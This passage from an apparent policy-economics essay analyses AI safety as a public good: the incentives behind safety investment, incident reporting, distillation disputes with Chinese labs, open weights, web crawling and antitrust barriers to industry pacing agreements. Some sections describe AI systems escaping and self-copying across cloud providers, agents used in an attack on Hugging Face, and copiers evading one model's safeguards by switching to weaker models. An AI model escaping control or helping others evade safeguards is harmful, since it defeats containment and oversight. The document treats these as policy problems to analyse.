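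Trout's other evidence is a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts said safety research should have more or much more priority. When the question's examples of safety research included biased AI decisions, about the same share wanted more priority, but fewer chose "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. But the experts gave their opinions about priorities and didn't report what companies spend, and they may have found bias less urgent for other reasons. The argument that customers don't pay to prevent rare disasters is stronger than this evidence for it.

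### One model provider and several client companies

Many customers are businesses that use a model to serve their own customers. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) worked out how much these businesses and their provider would spend on safety. In Tsoy's example, competing travel agencies use the same provider's model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, that agency's reputation suffers.

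The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. It then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. Each agency decides how much further training to pay for, and finally how much to sell. An agency's cost per sale is

a + b/s^β, where s = k + n^ρ

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and s is the total safety training behind the agency's chatbot. The agency supplies k and the provider supplies n. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data are less suited to the agency's work than the agency's own data. The numbers b and β determine how much accidents cost and how quickly training reduces that cost.

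Each client adds to the provider's safety work until s reaches the level the client wants. If it wants s to be 100 and the provider's training is worth 60, the client adds 40. If the provider's contribution rises to 70, the client adds only 30, and its chatbot is no safer than before. The provider makes chatbots safer only if its contribution alone exceeds the level the clients would have chosen. This is more likely when there are many clients, because a single investment increases the fees that all of them will pay.

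Competition makes clients spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A client with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take business from the others. With m clients, a saving that adds 1 to the industry's profit adds (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) to the profit of the client that made it, where γ measures how similar their products are. With three clients and a γ of 0.5, that client gains 1.67 and each of the other two loses 0.33. In this case, if doubling training halves the avoidable cost of accidents, clients choose a level of safety 29% above the one that maximises industry profit.

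Travellers also benefit when agencies have lower costs. With this benefit included, the three clients in Tsoy's model choose a level of safety about 9% too low. They would choose too high a level only if γ were above about 0.78. This calculation leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to travellers. Including that harm doesn't always raise the best level of safety, because lower costs lead to more sales, and some accidents happen however good the training is.

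More competition can also reduce safety. In the same example, the safety level falls by about 7% if a third client joins the other two, because each client sells less and so gains less from a lower cost per sale.

The provider may invest too little because it does not receive the full value of its work. Suppose further training costs it 20 and is worth 10 to each of three clients. If the provider and the clients have equal bargaining power, it can raise each fee by 5. It would receive 15 for training that costs 20 and is worth 30, so it doesn't do it. The clients would be better off if they jointly paid the missing 5, but they negotiate separately and each would rather leave it to the others. When the clients still do some training themselves, the provider's underinvestment mainly wastes money, because they pay more to reach the same level of safety. Tsoy says only that the provider "may"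 underinvest, since strong competition among clients can also push its investment above the level best for the industry.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk. The model covers errors such as toxic answers and bad advice, which become steadily rarer with more training and cost the client money when they happen. If a disaster mostly harmed outsiders and brought no fines, clients would pay nothing to prevent it. The model also has only one provider, so it has no spillovers between frontier developers. Tsoy sketches a version with several providers, in which competition lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. The providers in that version don't learn from one another either.

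### Research that costs the same however much a company sells

Trout explains why rivalry between developers could reduce research even if nobody copied anything. A developer has to pay for safety research before it knows how much it will sell. Suppose a method costs 12 to develop and would save 20 across the whole market. A company that served the whole market would develop it. If three companies each served a third of the market, each would save only 6.7, so none would develop it alone, although all three would gain by sharing the cost, as with a test suite.

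Trout thinks the problem is worst for exploratory research. Developers already work hard to refine methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. This work improves their products. But many experts think more capable AI will need new approaches, such as systems designed from the start to be safe. A company that explores them pays for many failures, and if it succeeds, its rivals can copy the result.

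Trout infers this from the general economics of research, without figures on what developers spend on safety. Evidence from other industries is mixed. One study Trout cites found that companies in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, as the argument predicts, but later work contradicted that finding.

### The best effort, the weakest and the sum

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everybody contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it can also be the smallest contribution or the largest. Suppose three developers put in efforts of 2, 5 and 8:

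| Rule | Amount everyone gets | If the first developer raises its effort from 2 to 3 | Example in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 16 | Collecting incident reports |
| Weakest link | 2 | 3 | Preventing a leak or an escape |
| Best shot | 8 | 8 | Discovering a method |

Discovering a method is a best-shot good because nobody needs the second-best method when everybody can use the best one. Developers therefore gain most by pooling their money, as with a shared test suite, instead of each running its own project. The money should go to whoever is most likely to succeed, which may be a university. Since nobody can be sure who that is, funding a few different attempts also makes sense.

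Leaks follow the weakest-link rule if several developers have models with the same dangerous ability and a thief needs to steal only one. Suppose that stronger security costs four developers 6 each and a fifth 12, and is worth 10 to each developer if all five adopt it. The fifth would lose 2, so it refuses, and the other four each miss a gain of 4. If each of the four paid the fifth 0.75, the fifth would gain 1 and the others would still gain 3.25 each. Developers with strong security should therefore help pay for security at the weakest. But if thieves do not look for the easiest target, or if AI systems escape through unrelated mistakes, every careless developer adds to the danger, and the total risk is better described as the sum of the risks at each developer.

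Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested how people behave under these rules. In theory, people should free-ride least under the weakest-link rule, because holding back reduces what they themselves receive, and most under the best-shot rule, because they can wait for somebody else to contribute. Experiments in which participants moved one after another strongly confirmed both predictions. This suggests that developers need outside money more for discovering new methods than for keeping up with one another's security. But developers often can't see how good their rivals' security is, so they may find it harder to match one another than the participants did.

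### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

A developer that reports an incident pays for the investigation and risks lawsuits and bad publicity. It already knows what went wrong, so the report mainly helps others. As with the shared precaution, all developers could gain if they all reported, but each does better by staying silent while the others report.

Anonymity makes reporting an incident less risky for a developer, but as long as reporting has any downside, a self-interested developer still does better by saying nothing. Aviation also rewards people for reporting. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers and removed the names before sharing them. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. A similar system for AI could reduce penalties for developers that report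 incidents, or let developers read others' reports only if they submit their own.

Hiding the source is harder in AI because there are few frontier developers. A report about an unusual model or a large cyber test might reveal which developer wrote it even without a name, and removing the details could make the report useless. Employees could report anonymously to an outside body, but their employer might still recognise the incident and guess who had known about it.

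Developers may also agree to share reports with each other but not with the public, because one company's bad news can damage trust in all of them. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer. According to Trout, damaging information about both companies began to come out in court, and other nuclear operators pressed the two companies to settle. The settlement protected the industry's reputation, but the public lost a source of information about its safety.

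By 2026, some reporting was compulsory. A California law in force since January requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state can keep individual reports confidential but must publish anonymised summaries from 2027. The European Union's AI Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

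These laws give developers a reason to report incidents whether or not their rivals do. But a yearly summary may reach other developers too late, or contain too little detail, to help them fix the same flaw. Public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on news coverage, so they omit most near misses that aren't known outside the company.

### Plans for when prevention fails

When several organisations have to act together to contain an incident, they need more than information about it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and say little about how companies and governments would work together if prevention failed. Preparing for a joint response is expensive for the organisation that does it, while the benefits are spread across society. Companies may also prefer vague plans, which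 leave them more room to negotiate with regulators and rivals.

Suppose an AI system has copied itself to computers at three cloud companies. If two shut it down and the third doesn't notice or waits for legal advice, the system keeps running. This is a weakest-link problem, and each company's best response depends on what it expects the others to do. Mengesha cites experiments on climate change in which cooperation collapsed when participants didn't know the threshold for catastrophe, even though they would have preferred to cooperate.

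Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would choose scenarios, such as a model that escapes but cannot improve itself. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then file plans in a standard form, stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios. The scenarios could be public while the plans remained confidential.

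A company with a good plan could receive lighter regulation, access to public computing power or government contracts. It could also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own conditions were met, which would make it costly to file a plan without meaning to follow it. But somebody would have to decide, possibly in the middle of a crisis, whether those conditions had been met. Companies might therefore choose conditions that are easy to dispute or unlikely to occur. Nobody has tried the registry, so its value is unknown, but two organisations could at least use it to discover before a crisis that each expects the other to act.

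### Published research and shared funds

Developers do publish safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. It found few or no papers on making systems safe by design, the kind of exploratory work that Trout expects companies to neglect. The count doesn't show how much the research cost or how much the companies left unpublished. Publishing can help a company recruit researchers and win regulators' trust, so companies would publish some research even if they placed no value on their rivals' safety.

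Shared funds for safety research are small compared with the spending of the companies that benefit from them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists. The low end of Koivula and Tlaie's range for a top company's capital spending is $19 billion, about 1,900 times as much. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from public and private sources for research on keeping AI systems under control. By February 2026, the total had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

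These sums show how little money goes to research that several organisations fund jointly and can all use. They don't include what developers spend on their own safety research, so they can't show how much the industry underinvests overall.

British taxpayers help fund the Alignment Project, and American and Chinese developers can use the methods it pays for. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) draw on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to ask whether the concept of a public good helps with such problems. The team includes researchers from Oxford, Tsinghua University and Beijing-based Concordia AI.

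The idea fits published methods well, but it fits less well when a developer keeps a method secret, or when using a method takes computing power and experts that poorer countries lack. Governments may also hesitate to share a method that makes a rival country's models more useful as well as safer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made models both more useful and safer. A government that funds such research therefore has to weigh the lower risk of an accident abroad against the help it gives foreign competitors. That conflict is smaller for methods that only prevent leaks or detect dangerous behaviour.

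## What released models give to rivals and take from them

A developer that publishes a safety method chooses to give it away. Selling access to a new model also gives rivals useful knowledge, often against the developer's will.

Rivals learn from a released model what is possible. Suppose ten research directions look equally promising, only one works, and each costs 5 to try. A developer that tries them in random order spends 27.5 on average to find the one that works. A rival that can infer the right direction from the product spends 5. For example, OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 that training a model to reason at length before answering made it much better at mathematics and programming, and other companies had similar models within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models, came from the companies with the most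 computing power, and discusses replication as a way for others to keep up.

Rivals can also copy some of the new model's abilities by distillation, and if the developer publishes the weights, they get the model itself.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" by sending the teacher many questions and adjusting the student's weights until it gives similar answers. In the original form, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the student also trains on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible answer. If the teacher rates a photograph as 70% likely to show a wolf, 29% a dog and 1% a cat, the student learns that wolves look more like dogs than like cats. A company that only buys a rival's answers usually gets the text without the probabilities, so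 it needs more examples.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Most of them forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing models. If an exchange with a model costs 5 cents, a rival can buy 100 million exchanges for $5 million, but permission to train on them is not for sale.

### What American developers allege

OpenAI said in early 2025 that it was reviewing evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models. In February 2026, it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American developers. Liu (2026) notes in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that DeepSeek had not responded publicly. Google also complained in February 2026 of coordinated copying by Chinese companies, according to Lawfare.

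Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven companies and gave much higher numbers:

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
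|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | None | No count |

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers for training. If so, those customers were harmed too, because their confidential data went to a company they had not chosen.

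The US government took the developers' side. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. It also calls DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

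The advisory contains at least one error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may only have given the wrong end date, but the mistake is a reason to examine the records behind the list.

### The replies and the independent evidence

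None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the September advisory. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless and said distillation is a common practice that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times.

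Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to build Kimi K3, which it launched in July 2026. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee who replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. Several researchers also objected that officials had shown no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

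The employee's answer makes it unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's outputs, although Moonshot could have used some of them late in training. The answer doesn't rule out copying from earlier Claude models. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's copying is mostly about Opus, a different line of Claude models.

*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* mentions users' reports that Moonshot's K3 calls itself Claude, and tests by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that found the same. But the internet is full of Claude's answers, so a model could pick up the name without any covert campaign. The tests suggest that K3's training data contained text from Claude, but they don't show how much or how Moonshot got it.

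K3's performance doesn't settle the question either. The Information reports that K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a coding leaderboard run by Arena, whose chief executive said this challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by distillation. But a distilled model can surpass its teacher with further training. Lambert adds in *How distillation is used today* that the best open models now serve as teachers, so a developer can distil without using Claude or GPT.

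American companies do this too. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia, describes how Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its Inkling model. It notes that this was legal, while similar use of GPT's or Claude's answers is prohibited.

Large-scale copying probably happened, since Anthropic can see the traffic on its own service and the government agencies reached a similar conclusion. It is unknown how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from this copying. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of its contribution because a few well-chosen examples can teach a model more than many ordinary ones.

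### Cheaper technology and weaker rewards

Suppose a model costs 100 to develop. Without copying, the developer earns 130 and users gain 60, so society's net gain is 90. With copying, the developer earns only 80, but users and the copier together gain 150. Once the model exists, copying raises society's net gain to 130. But a developer that expects to be copied would lose 20, so it doesn't build the model.

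A licence could in principle solve this problem. The developer would want at least 50 for permission to copy, because copying lowers its earnings from 130 to 80. Users and the copier together gain 90, but the copier has to pass much of that on to users through lower prices. If the copier keeps only 40, no licence fee suits both sides. The market would be missing even if bargaining cost nothing, because the users who benefit most are not part of the bargain.

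In a letter to US lawmakers in June, Anthropic said that copying turned "hundreds of billions of dollars" of American investment into a subsidy for rivals. That figure measures how much American companies invest and gives little indication of how much copying reduces their investment. Their spending has continued to grow, though it might have grown faster without copying. The reward for investing also makes developers race, so if copying reduces that reward, it may slow the most dangerous part of the competition.

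The longer rivals take to catch up, the less a developer loses to copying. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models, most of them open, had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute finding that, on cyber tasks, recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Open models were somewhat further behind on long cyber tasks. These gaps don't isolate the effect of distillation, because open models also improve through their developers' own research.

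A short gap also reduces what safeguards achieve. Suppose criminals would use a model to do damage of 5 a month for the 24 months it stays useful, and a safeguard costing 40 would prevent all 120 of that damage. If a copy without safeguards appears after six months and the criminals switch to it, the safeguard prevents only 30, which is less than it costs.

Anthropic says its safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model. This is clearly true of safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests and staff who ban abusive accounts. It is less clear for the model's own tendency to refuse dangerous requests. In the tests of K3's persona, its default behaviour matched Claude's on the questions about safety. But Moonshot may have trained K3 to behave this way, or K3 may have learned it from other models. A few test questions also don't show how K3 would respond to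 a determined attacker.

One developer's safeguards can also push copiers toward another developer's models. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, gave up because of that model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. Developers with similar models therefore all depend on the safeguards of the least protected one.

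### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights lets anyone run it, modify it and study how it works. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' data to the developer, and customers can keep using it if the developer raises its prices or closes. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that K3 came within three points of Claude Fable 5 at a much lower cost per task.

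The developer receives only a small part of these benefits. It may still publish the weights to attract staff, sell computing power for running the model, or weaken a rival that charges for a similar one.

The main negative externality is misuse. Users can retrain an open model to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot see what they do with it. The harm falls on their victims. The developer therefore ignores most of the benefits and most of the harm, so we cannot determine from economic theory alone whether it releases models too often or too rarely.

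A developer can withdraw a closed model but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Suppose a model is worth 10 a month to society for 24 months, but there is a 10% chance that it has an undiscovered ability that would cause damage of 600 over that time. Three months of testing would reveal the ability, and the developer would then withhold the weights. Publishing at once is worth 240 − 60 = 180. Testing first is worth 0.9 × 210 = 189, so the delay is worthwhile.

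The developer could also sell access to a closed model immediately and withdraw it after three months if the tests revealed the danger. If the damage is spread evenly over the 24 months, this option is worth 30 + 189 − 7.5 = 211.5. But if open weights are worth 12 a month because more people can use and improve them, publishing them immediately is worth 288 − 60 = 228, slightly more than testing first and more than the closed service. The case for open weights therefore depends on how large the additional benefits are and how bad the undiscovered danger could be.

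Supporters of open weights argue that a release should be judged only by the harm it adds to what is already possible. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, releasing another adds little harm. This is a good argument for releasing a model that lags behind other open models, but a poor one for releasing the first open model with a dangerous ability. Developers that each expect a rival to publish soon could also use it to justify releasing first.

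Releasing a model's weights shares its abilities but usually not the training data or research behind them. It therefore falls far short of the immediate and full publication that, in Gan's model, removes the reason to race.

### Websites that many developers crawl

Developers also depend on text that none of them made, because they train models largely on web pages. They collect these pages with crawlers, which are programs that visit websites and copy their text. Copying the text leaves it intact for others, but each visit uses the website's computers and bandwidth.

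The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown 50% since January 2024, mostly because of bots. Bots made up about 35% of page views but 65% of the foundation's most expensive traffic, because they request many rarely read pages that it has to fetch from its central data centres.

Suppose five developers each gain 3 from crawling a website, and each imposes a cost of 1 on its owner. The owner blocks all crawlers if the total cost exceeds 4. The first four developers gain 12 in total, but when the fifth joins, they all lose access. The fifth ignores the 12 that the others lose. If one organisation crawled the site and shared its copy, all five could use the text and the owner would bear a cost of only 1. The nonprofit Common Crawl does this, but developers also run their own crawlers to get newer or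 more complete text.

Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains behind popular training datasets. In one year, owners used robots.txt to fully restrict about 5% of all the text in C4, a large dataset of web pages, and over 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. The websites' terms of service restricted 45% of C4. These rules often also affect researchers and archives that do not train commercial models.

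Restrictions have since spread among news sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao found in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) that the share of reputable news sites asking at least one AI crawler not to collect their content rose from 23% in September 2023 to almost 60% in May 2025. Only about 9% of misinformation sites did so. If developers obey these requests, the text they can freely use becomes less reliable on average. But compliance is voluntary, so these counts don't measure what developers actually collect.

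### Machine-written text in later training data

People also publish text that AI models wrote, and later models train on it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested the effects of repeating this over many generations. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second on the first one's output, and continued this way. The models got steadily worse, and later ones produced repetitive nonsense.

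When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare facts disappear first. If a fact appears in 1% of texts, a sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A model trained only on that sample won't learn the fact, and neither will later models trained only on its output. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in every generation, the models deteriorated much less.

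Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text on the internet adds to old text rather than replacing it. In a simple statistical model, they showed that the error grows with every generation if each new dataset replaces the last, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its original level if the data accumulate. Their experiments with language and image models gave similar results. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), however, showed in *Strong Model Collapse* that, in their theoretical setting, even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

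These findings make a sudden collapse unlikely as long as developers keep their old data. Developers can also filter the text they collect, and distillation shows that well-chosen machine-written text can improve a model. A smaller externality remains, because people who fill the internet with poor machine-written text make every developer spend more on filtering and put developers without a large collection of older text at a disadvantage.

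### Paying for text

Developers have begun to buy permission to use text. Press reports put News Corp's agreement with OpenAI at more than $250 million over five years, Reddit's with Google at about $60 million a year, and the *New York Times*' with Amazon at $20 million to $25 million a year. HarperCollins offered some authors a share of a $5,000 fee per book for a three-year licence. These deals often include the right to display articles or use new material, so their prices aren't directly comparable.

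Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated copies it had downloaded. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the settlement doesn't show what a developer would pay for a licence.

Unlike large publishers, millions of small websites can't negotiate individually with AI developers. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which protects and delivers many websites, introduced a system called pay per crawl. A website owner sets a price per request, and Cloudflare lets a crawler in only if its operator agrees to pay. Cloudflare collects the money, so the two sides don't have to find each other or draw up a contract.

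At 1 cent per page, a billion pages would cost a developer $10 million, which a frontier developer could afford but most university researchers could not. Pay per crawl works only if Cloudflare can recognise crawlers, and an owner cannot charge for text that is already in old datasets or on other websites. A single page rarely makes a noticeable difference to a model, so small owners have little bargaining power unless they negotiate together.

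### Chips, memory, power and staff

Developers also compete for scarce equipment and people. The resulting rise in chip prices is a pecuniary externality, since sellers gain what buyers lose. Higher prices also direct chips to buyers who can earn more with them and encourage manufacturers to build factories. The same is true of memory, which became much more expensive for phone and computer makers in late 2025 as manufacturers switched production to AI chips.

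Higher pay for researchers is mostly a transfer from companies to their staff. Epoch AI reports that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. The gap makes it harder for DeepSeek to hire researchers, but society loses nothing if those who work elsewhere are as productive there as their pay suggests.

Rising demand for electricity can cause both price effects and real losses. PJM, which runs the power grid in 13 US states and Washington, D.C., pays power plants to be available when demand is high. The price it pays rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total cost to data centres. Most of the extra money was a transfer from electricity customers to the owners of power plants. But if an old coal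 plant runs longer as a result, the harm from its smoke is an ordinary externality.

A real loss also occurs when a developer doesn't pay the full cost of what it uses. Suppose a new data centre is worth 30 to the developer but needs power lines that cost 100. The developer wouldn't build it if it had to pay the full 100. If the regulator instead spreads the cost over all customers and the developer pays only 10, it builds the data centre, households and other customers pay the remaining 90, and society loses 70.

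Companies can also waste resources by acquiring them to weaken a rival. A developer that hoards chips it doesn't need, or hires researchers only to keep them from a competitor, may gain market share while the chips and researchers produce less than they could elsewhere.

Higher prices can cause a loss even without such motives if the buyers they displace were producing benefits for others. Suppose a university needs a chip for safety research that would be worth 50 to society, but can pay only 11. When the price rises from 10 to 12, the chip goes to a company that earns 12 with it, and society loses 38. The same happens when a developer hires an outside evaluator whose work helped the whole industry. The salary reflects what the evaluator is worth to that developer, while other companies and the public lose tests they had never paid for.

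## Why developers rarely contract with each other, and what industry bodies achieve

Developers could in principle settle many of these effects by contract. In the example of three developers and a precaution, an agreement that binds nobody until all have signed would leave each with 18 instead of 0. Yet developers' contracts with one another mostly cover things one side can sell to the other, such as computing power or access to a model. None of their public agreements so far imposes a penalty for falling below a minimum level of safety work or exceeding a maximum speed.

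### What the contract would have to say

The contract would have to describe the precaution precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether a company had taken it. It would also have to specify the deadline, who may check compliance, the penalty for a breach, and the terms on which new companies can join.

In the example, a developer gains 2 by skipping the precaution, so a penalty above 2 is enough to deter a breach if every breach is detected. If only one breach in five is detected, the penalty must be above 10. If the precaution costs 25 instead of 12, the developer gains 25 − 10 = 15 by skipping it, and at the same detection rate the penalty must be above 75.

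Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested possible terms in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, he proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer trained it further or released it. Developers could also limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training runs they do, or their use of AI to improve AI. Computing power is probably the easiest of these to measure. Somebody would have to observe a company's research to check how it uses AI there.

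### Why it is hard to write and enforce

A careful security check and a superficial one can both produce a reassuring report. To tell them apart, rivals would need to see a developer's models, defences and training plans, the things it least wants them to see. An embedded evaluator could do the checking without passing on the developer's secrets. This removes part of the obstacle to a contract, as long as the other signatories trust the evaluator and the evaluator can tell them about a breach.

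No contract can list every future harm. One drafted in 2025 might have required a security check before each release. But about 95% of the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face ran an internal OpenAI research model, according to Holland & Knight, so a rule about releases would have missed most of them. A contract could instead require "reasonable care" at all times, but then a court or arbitrator would have to decide after each incident what that meant, in a field with few settled standards.

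Companies outside the contract can also undermine it. If a fourth developer enters the market and doesn't sign, it gains 30 from the other three's precautions and takes none itself. Suppose it also uses the time it saves to take business worth 7 from each of them. Each signatory still gains 11 from the contract, but would be better off without it if it lost more than 18 in business. Foreign rivals cause the same difficulty, and a contract can't bind companies that don't exist yet.

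The public isn't a party to the contract either, so developers might agree on a delay that benefits them but not society. Competition law protects customers from such agreements, but without an exception it can also prohibit a delay that would benefit the public.

### Competition law in the United States

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as those to fix prices or simply limit output, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

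A joint slowdown could count as a limit on output under antitrust law. Holland & Knight's lawyers think a court would look more favorably on companies that invest together in safety research while each sets its own timetable. A federal law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, already gives some protection to joint research, but an agreement to do less research is not joint research. Under the Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research, and companies that notify the government in advance pay only actual damages, instead of triple, if they lose a lawsuit.

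Safety is a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because companies cannot defend such an agreement under antitrust law by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

Companies also lack general official guidance on cooperating with competitors. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued guidelines in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. The newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*, from AI Central, reports that the agencies began consulting on a replacement in February 2026. They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

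Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both positions can be correct, because those talks appear to have been about safety cooperation, not a joint slowdown.

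Officials reacted sceptically. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited developers to bring him their concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* adds that the department was considering new guidance, and that Woodward pointed to a 2014 statement in which the two agencies said companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking the law.

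That statement would be a good model for guidance on sharing a newly discovered flaw or a method for detecting an escaped agent. It would help less with release dates, training budgets or the pace of development, because companies compete on these. Guidance also gives less protection than an exemption, because customers and rivals can still sue over conduct the agency has said it won't prosecute, though judges may take the agency's view into account.

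Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that by early November the House had passed its version of that bill, but the Senate had not started its debate. As described, the exemption would cover warnings about dangers but not an agreement to slow down.

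In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts about such an agreement. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department reviews a specific plan. One warned that industries have a long history of restricting competition in the name of safety. Another accepted that without an exemption, fear of lawsuits could discourage useful cooperation, but still preferred to leave the law unchanged.

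*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) went further and called the request for an exemption "a ruse". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that smaller technology companies also feared a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Their fear is reasonable whatever the developers' motives, since a safety rule that costs 10 million a year burdens a company with sales of 50 million much more than one with sales of 50 billion.

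### Competition law in the European Union

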